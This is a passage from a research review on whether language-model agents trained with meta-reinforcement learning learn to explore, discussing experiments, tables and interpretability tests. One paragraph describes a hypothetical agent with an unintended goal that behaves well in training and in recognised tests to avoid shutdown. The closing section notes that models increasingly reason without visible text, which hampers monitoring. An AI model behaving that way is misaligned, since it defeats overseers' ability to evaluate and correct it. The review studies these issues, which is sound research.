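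The second and third tests require a researcher to find the relevant activity first, and failing to find it doesn't show that it is absent. The Sokoban experiments come closest to passing the second test, because writing a different plan into the network changed the agent's route. But the intervention changed the plan rather than the agent's prediction of how well the plan would turn out.

A behavioural test can help before anyone has found such activity. Suppose that touching blue tiles sometimes has a harmful effect, which changes from episode to episode. The agent touches one and is harmed, then later sees the bot cross a row of them unharmed. A follower that only steers will cross after the bot, while an agent that predicts the results of its own steps can go around. Training would have to include many changing effects, because otherwise even an agent capable of search would have no reason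 to predict this one. A large table of stored responses could still pass, so the researcher should test combinations of effects and layouts absent from training.

Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent for which forecasts based on behaviour would fail altogether. It has an unintended goal and knows that its designers may shut it down if it acts badly. In training it behaves exactly like an agent with the intended goal, and would do the same in any test it recognised. The follower is far simpler, and a bot walking the wrong way was enough to expose it. A researcher would need the internal evidence in the last two rows of the table to expose an agent that could recognise tests.

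## Apply the tests to language-model agents

After training a language model to predict text, many developers train it further with reinforcement learning. This second stage is meta-RL when the model trains on many tasks, the transcript of the current task serves as its memory, and its return depends on using earlier feedback. A maths problem that the model answers in one go fails the last condition, because no feedback arrives before the answer. In Minesweeper, each board is a task and the mines are the hidden facts. The game meets the last condition because each safe square the model opens helps it locate the mines.

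Even a model that plays each Minesweeper board only once has to infer where the mines are from its history, much as a bandit agent infers payout probabilities. Many researchers nonetheless reserve the term "meta-reinforcement learning" for training across repeated attempts at the same task. Repeated attempts lengthen the history and let training reward an action in an early attempt for a success in a later one.

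In other respects, language-model agents match the meta-reinforcement learning setting only loosely. Feedback is often text, such as a message that the task is not complete, and it can reveal more than a reward would. To withhold the reward input, a researcher therefore has to remove or alter every sentence that reveals the outcome. This control matters because Kwon and colleagues found that language models improved nearly as much with reversed scores as with true ones. The prompt usually explains the rules too, so less is hidden from the agent than in a bandit task. Training also starts from a model already pretrained on a great deal of text about games, search and learning.

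### Three attempts at one task

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to succeed within three attempts. After each failure the model wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong. It then restarted the same task with the failed attempt and the reflection in its context. The return for an action at step $t$ of attempt $n$ was

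$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m>n} \gamma^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

where $g_t^{(n)}$ is the return from the rest of that attempt, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the whole return of a later attempt $m$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, normally 0.6. The baseline used the same training algorithm but treated every attempt as independent. Both versions had the same budget of attempts for each update of the weights.

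The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. In Webshop, a simulated online shop, the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description.

| Environment | Training | First attempt | Within two | Within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Single attempts | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | Across attempts | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | Single attempts | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
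| Minesweeper | Across attempts | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | Single attempts | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | Across attempts | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

The training setup in Minesweeper favors the agent trained across attempts, despite its weaker first attempts. A success earned a reward of 10, so with $\gamma = 0.6$ it was worth 10 on the first attempt, 6 on the second and 3.6 on the third, ignoring discounting within an attempt. At the success rates in the table, the agent trained across attempts earns about 6.0 per board and the other agent about 5.4. The order would reverse if $\gamma$ were below about 0.36.

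These success rates don't establish that the agent learned from its failures. Success within several attempts can rise even if an agent forgets each attempt, as long as its choices vary. If all Minesweeper boards were equally hard, an agent with a 44.1 percent chance of solving a board on each attempt would solve 69 percent within two independent attempts and 83 percent within three, more than the trained agent achieved. Boards differ in difficulty, so an agent that forgets would gain less than this from retrying. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* also points out that a model can give the same wrong answer in many parallel samples. Wiping the context before the second attempt would distinguish learning from varied retries, because only an agent that uses its first attempt should then do worse.

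The content of the memory did matter. On Sokoban, Jiang and colleagues reached 56.4 percent with an agent that kept only its reflections, and 34.8 percent with one that kept only the record of its moves. Each agent trained separately, and the second may have done worse simply because its records were long. A Sokoban player can see the whole puzzle, so a better second attempt comes from correcting a bad plan rather than from discovering a fact about the task.

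Jiang and colleagues also tested transfer in a text-based household simulator. After training on four kinds of chore, the agent trained across attempts succeeded on 81.0 percent of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1 percent for the baseline. The training chores included heating an object, so cooling one is a fairly small step outside the training distribution.

### New games, with every episode scored

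*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured adaptation more directly. The model played three episodes of each task and was rewarded for the number of successes. The paper reports the success rate of each episode separately, so a model that varied its retries without remembering earlier episodes would have shown about the same rate in all three.

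They trained Qwen3-8B on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, then tested it on mazes and on Mastermind, a game of guessing a hidden sequence. The baseline trained on the same games with reward for single episodes. In the third episode, the success rates were:

| Test game | Before training | Single-episode reward | Reward across episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
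| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

The model trained across episodes succeeded more often with each episode, while the baseline's success rate soon levelled off or fell. This is good evidence of in-context adaptation. In the mazes, an agent could achieve some of this improvement by repeating a route that worked and changing one that failed. Mastermind allowed only three guesses per episode, so a model that failed could make full use of its clues only by combining them across episodes. But Mastermind was not entirely unfamiliar, because Wordle also involves guessing a hidden sequence from feedback on each position.

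Lin and colleagues measured exploration by counting the new maze squares each model visited in the second episode after failing the first. The untrained model visited 1.64, the baseline 4.11 and the model trained across episodes 4.69. About four fifths of the increase therefore appeared without any reward across episodes. The comparison is imperfect because each model failed on a different set of mazes.

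Lin and colleagues' system prompt told the model to use information from earlier episodes, and the model already wrote out its reasoning before they trained it. Their claim that the training objective alone caused the model's reflections on past failures is therefore too strong. The instruction is unlikely to explain the difference between the trained models, but it makes the reflections weaker evidence of an emergent strategy.

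They found larger gains with larger models, mostly in the third episode. The 14-billion-parameter model sometimes did worse in the first episode, which could mean that it gave up early success for information. However, for this comparison they chose the checkpoint of each model with the highest third-episode success on the test games. This inflates the third-episode scores and favours checkpoints that do well in the third episode at the expense of the first.

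### A bonus for making progress

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, apply the idea within a single answer. They divide a model's written reasoning on a maths problem into blocks $z_0, z_1, \dots$ and treat each block as an episode. Let $J_j$ be the chance of a correct answer if the researchers stop the reasoning after block $j$ and make the model answer at once. Besides the reward for a correct final answer, the model receives a bonus for the progress each block makes:

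$$r_{\text{progress}}(z_j) = J_j - J_{j-1}$$

If a block raises the chance of a correct answer from 30 to 50 percent, its bonus is 0.2.

A block that tests an idea and improves the model's best guess earns an immediate bonus, so exploration is no longer an unrewarded by-product here. A block that helps only later may earn nothing or lose reward. The bonus therefore resembles the one-step process reward that led Wu and colleagues' agents to look only one step ahead, although the final reward still favours blocks that help later.

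On five maths benchmarks, one model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 54.5 percent before this training, 55.0 after training on final answers alone, and 55.9 with the bonus. A second model averaged 44.9, 46.0 and 47.1 percent under the same three conditions. Qu and colleagues accurately describe the gains with the bonus as two to three times those from training on final answers alone, but the difference is about one percentage point. The bonus had a larger effect on length, reducing the number of tokens needed by a factor of about 1.5 compared with training on final answers alone.

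This is only distantly related to the bandit agents. The problem is fully stated from the start, and no outside feedback arrives between blocks. The model is uncertain because it hasn't finished working out the answer, so a belief state would have no hidden facts to track.

*MAGE* (2026) returns to repeated episodes, this time against opponents drawn from a pool, and rewards only the last one. The setup therefore pays for testing an opponent even when the tests lose games. The methods differ in how much of the strategy their designers supplied:

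| Method | What earns reward | What the designers added |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Success, worth less on later attempts | A request to reflect after each failure |
| Lin and colleagues | Number of successes in three episodes | An instruction to use earlier episodes |
| *MAGE* | Result of the last episode | Written reflections carried between episodes |
| Qu and colleagues | Correct final answer | A bonus for progress in each block |

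In the first three, agents are rewarded for exploring only if it helps them succeed later. But when designers ask the agent to reflect, the habit of reflecting is not emergent, even if training improves the reflections.

### Prediction errors inside Llama

A language model may contain a learning algorithm before anyone trains it on tasks like these. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for one in Llama 3 70B, which they describe as trained only to predict the next token. They searched for prediction errors, the signals that drive temporal-difference learning:

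$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Suppose an action has an estimated value of 5, gives no immediate reward, and leads to a state whose best action is worth 8. With no discounting, the error is 0 + 8 − 5 = 3, so a learner would raise its estimate for the first action.

Llama represents each token as 8,192 numbers in each of its 80 blocks, and one number can contribute to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites this activity $h$ as a list of features $z$, then reconstructs the original as $\hat{h}$. It trains on the loss

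$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \beta\, \lVert z \rVert_1^2$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second keeps most features at zero, so each remaining feature is more likely to stand for one thing. The researchers can set a feature to zero, put the reconstruction back into the model and see what changes.

In the first task, Llama chose left or right twice per episode, then received a reward that depended on both choices. This version had no random transitions. Actions were random in the first seven of 30 episodes, and Llama chose them in the rest. It often learned the best choices. Q-learning predicted its behaviour better (a score of 2,729, where lower is better) than a learner that considered only immediate reward (2,864). If these scores cover the 4,600 choices that Llama made itself, Q-learning gave a typical choice a probability of about 55 percent, only slightly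 above chance.

The feature that best matched the prediction error correlated with it at 0.58. Setting this one feature to zero reduced Llama's return and made its behaviour less like Q-learning. Zeroing the feature least correlated with the error did not make the behaviour less like Q-learning. A stricter control would zero an equally active feature that tracks only reward, since reward and prediction error often rise together. Without that control, the intervention shows that Llama used information about outcomes, but is weaker evidence that it computed prediction errors.

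In the second task, Llama predicted the moves of a Q-learning agent on a grid. Its predictions got worse when Demircan and colleagues replaced the rewards in the transcript with random ones, so it was not relying only on the sequence of moves. Zeroing four features that correlated with the error at 0.75 or more also made its predictions worse, while zeroing control features made little difference.

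A simpler explanation is that Llama looks up what the agent did in the same state during its best episode so far. On a 5-by-5 grid with a fixed start, this rule and Llama made very similar predictions. On a 7-by-7 grid with random starts, the rule stayed near chance while Llama's predictions continued to improve, so simple look-up cannot explain Llama's predictions there. But because a Q-learning agent produced the moves, Llama may have represented action values to predict that agent without using Q-learning to choose its own actions.

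The third task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk through 15 named places and predicted the next place. Its features correlated more strongly with the successor representation, which records how often each place is likely to come up in the future, than with a table of single-step transitions (0.62 versus 0.49). Zeroing the feature that best matched the successor representation's prediction error lowered accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 percent. The maximum was 25 percent because each place had four equally likely next places.

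Demircan and colleagues found similar correlations in two other language models, Gemma-2-27B and Qwen2.5-72B, although both did worse than Llama on the first task. A model can therefore contain signals that resemble prediction errors even if it doesn't learn well from reward.

### The model before reinforcement learning

If researchers found the same signals in an agent after meta-RL, the signals might have been present before that training. To check, they need to test the model from before reinforcement learning on the same histories. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the original model produced the most varied sequences of actions, followed by the model trained across attempts and then the model trained on single attempts. Training across attempts therefore preserved some of the variety that single-attempt training removed. It also added skill, since the original model solved under 9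 percent of Minesweeper boards within three attempts.

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) gives another reason to suspect inheritance. Under 1 percent of the units in a layer were enough to predict whether a model would answer correctly. These units overlapped more than expected by chance in two models trained from the same original in different reinforcement-learning runs. Checking for these units in the original model would test whether both models inherited them.

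Zeroing the top 1 percent of these units in one early layer lowered maths accuracy from 75.2 percent to an average of 20.3, while zeroing random units barely changed it. Zeroing the top units had little effect on accuracy on short factual questions. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the units may overlap with those that have unusually large activity. Damage is also more likely to ruin a long answer than a short one. If it caused a fatal error in 1 percent of steps, only 37 percent of 100-step solutions would avoid one, even if the damaged units had nothing to do with reward.

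In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) directly compared a model before and during training. They trained one sparse autoencoder on activity from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and 12 later checkpoints, so each feature kept the same meaning throughout. The model answered maths problems in one attempt, so this is not meta-RL, but the method would carry over to it.

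The changes were small and concentrated near the output. The features that grew stronger mostly marked arithmetic operators, new steps and the formatting of formulas. The reward required a correct answer inside a special tag. A short training run raised accuracy by this standard from 5.0 to 17.5 percent, but raised accuracy regardless of formatting only from 27.5 to 30.8 percent. Most of the apparent improvement was in presenting answers that the model could already find. When Du and colleagues added the strengthened features to the original model's activity, its accuracy reached 19.2 percent with the tag required and 33.3 percent regardless of formatting.

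They then took 29 problems that a trained model got right but the original model got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token. The original solved all 29 at least once in 64 random samples, so those solutions were not completely absent before training. But this standard is easy to meet, because a model with only a 7 percent chance of success per sample has a 99 percent chance of at least one success in 64.

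Prompting the original model with a few worked examples is a useful second control. The examples raised its accuracy on a set of school maths problems from 39.6 to 74.8 percent, close to the trained model's 76.0 percent without examples. On harder problems it reached only 45.2 percent, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model. Longer training also raised accuracy when answers were scored regardless of formatting, from 30.0 to 40.8 percent in one run, so reinforcement learning did more than change the format.

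For a meta-trained agent, a researcher should likewise sample the original model repeatedly after the same failed attempts, with and without good examples of exploration in its prompt. If the original model sometimes explores as the agent does, training may have made an existing strategy more frequent. If it never does, the strategy is more likely to be new, though a better prompt might still produce it in the original model.

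### Familiar tests and unlisted strategies

A language model may also have read about the tests, since descriptions of bandits, the two-step task and good play in Mastermind have been in print for years. A model that recognises one of them can produce textbook behaviour without inferring the strategy from its history. Renaming the arms or objects helps only a little if the structure is still recognisable. A sharper test changes a rule so that the familiar strategy fails. In Mastermind, for example, a researcher could tell the model that the two kinds of feedback have swapped meanings. A model that reasons from the stated rules should adjust, while one that repeats a memorised method should make predictable mistakes.

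A researcher also cannot list every strategy the agent might be using. Wu and colleagues could calculate the best action because their agents had six tools and could make only a few calls. An agent in an online shop can type any search phrase, and it may switch between strategies during one task, so finding the nearest algorithm on a short list reveals little about what it is doing.

Researchers can still test narrower questions, such as whether an agent uses the record of an earlier failure. After a failed game of Minesweeper, they could edit the transcript to move the mine that ended the game, along with the numbers around it. If the agent then avoids the mine's new square and opens its old one, the record of the failure is guiding its choice. This test doesn't identify the whole strategy, but its conclusion doesn't depend on a complete list of rival explanations.

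### Written reasoning as evidence

Unlike bandit agents, language models can write explanations of their choices, which researchers can use as evidence. In one of Lin and colleagues' mazes, the model wrote that it had gone up from a certain square before and failed, so it would go right instead. It then went right and reached the goal. A researcher can check such a statement against the transcript and the next action. But a match doesn't prove that the text caused the choice, because the network also had the full record of its earlier moves.

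Jiang and colleagues' agent that kept only its reflections allows a stronger test, because everything it carried from one attempt to the next was readable text. A researcher could replace a reflection with one from another board, or reverse a single piece of advice in it, and see whether the next attempt changes accordingly. Editing the text is more informative than only reading it, because the network might respond to the text in an unexpected way.

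Another possible test is to stop the reasoning early, as Qu and colleagues did. If the model answers equally well after the first block of reasoning, the later blocks did not help it reach the answer. They tested a 32-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. On problems where it wrote 41 to 45 blocks, accuracy did not rise steadily as the reasoning continued, and sometimes fell. Phrases that look like checking or changing course are therefore poor evidence that the model is searching effectively.

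Training can also remove the text. In one of Du and colleagues' longer runs, answers to the training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while reward stayed high, but the model still wrote solutions of normal length on other benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A model that writes no plan may still have one, so researchers have to test its strategy by altering its history or its internal activity.
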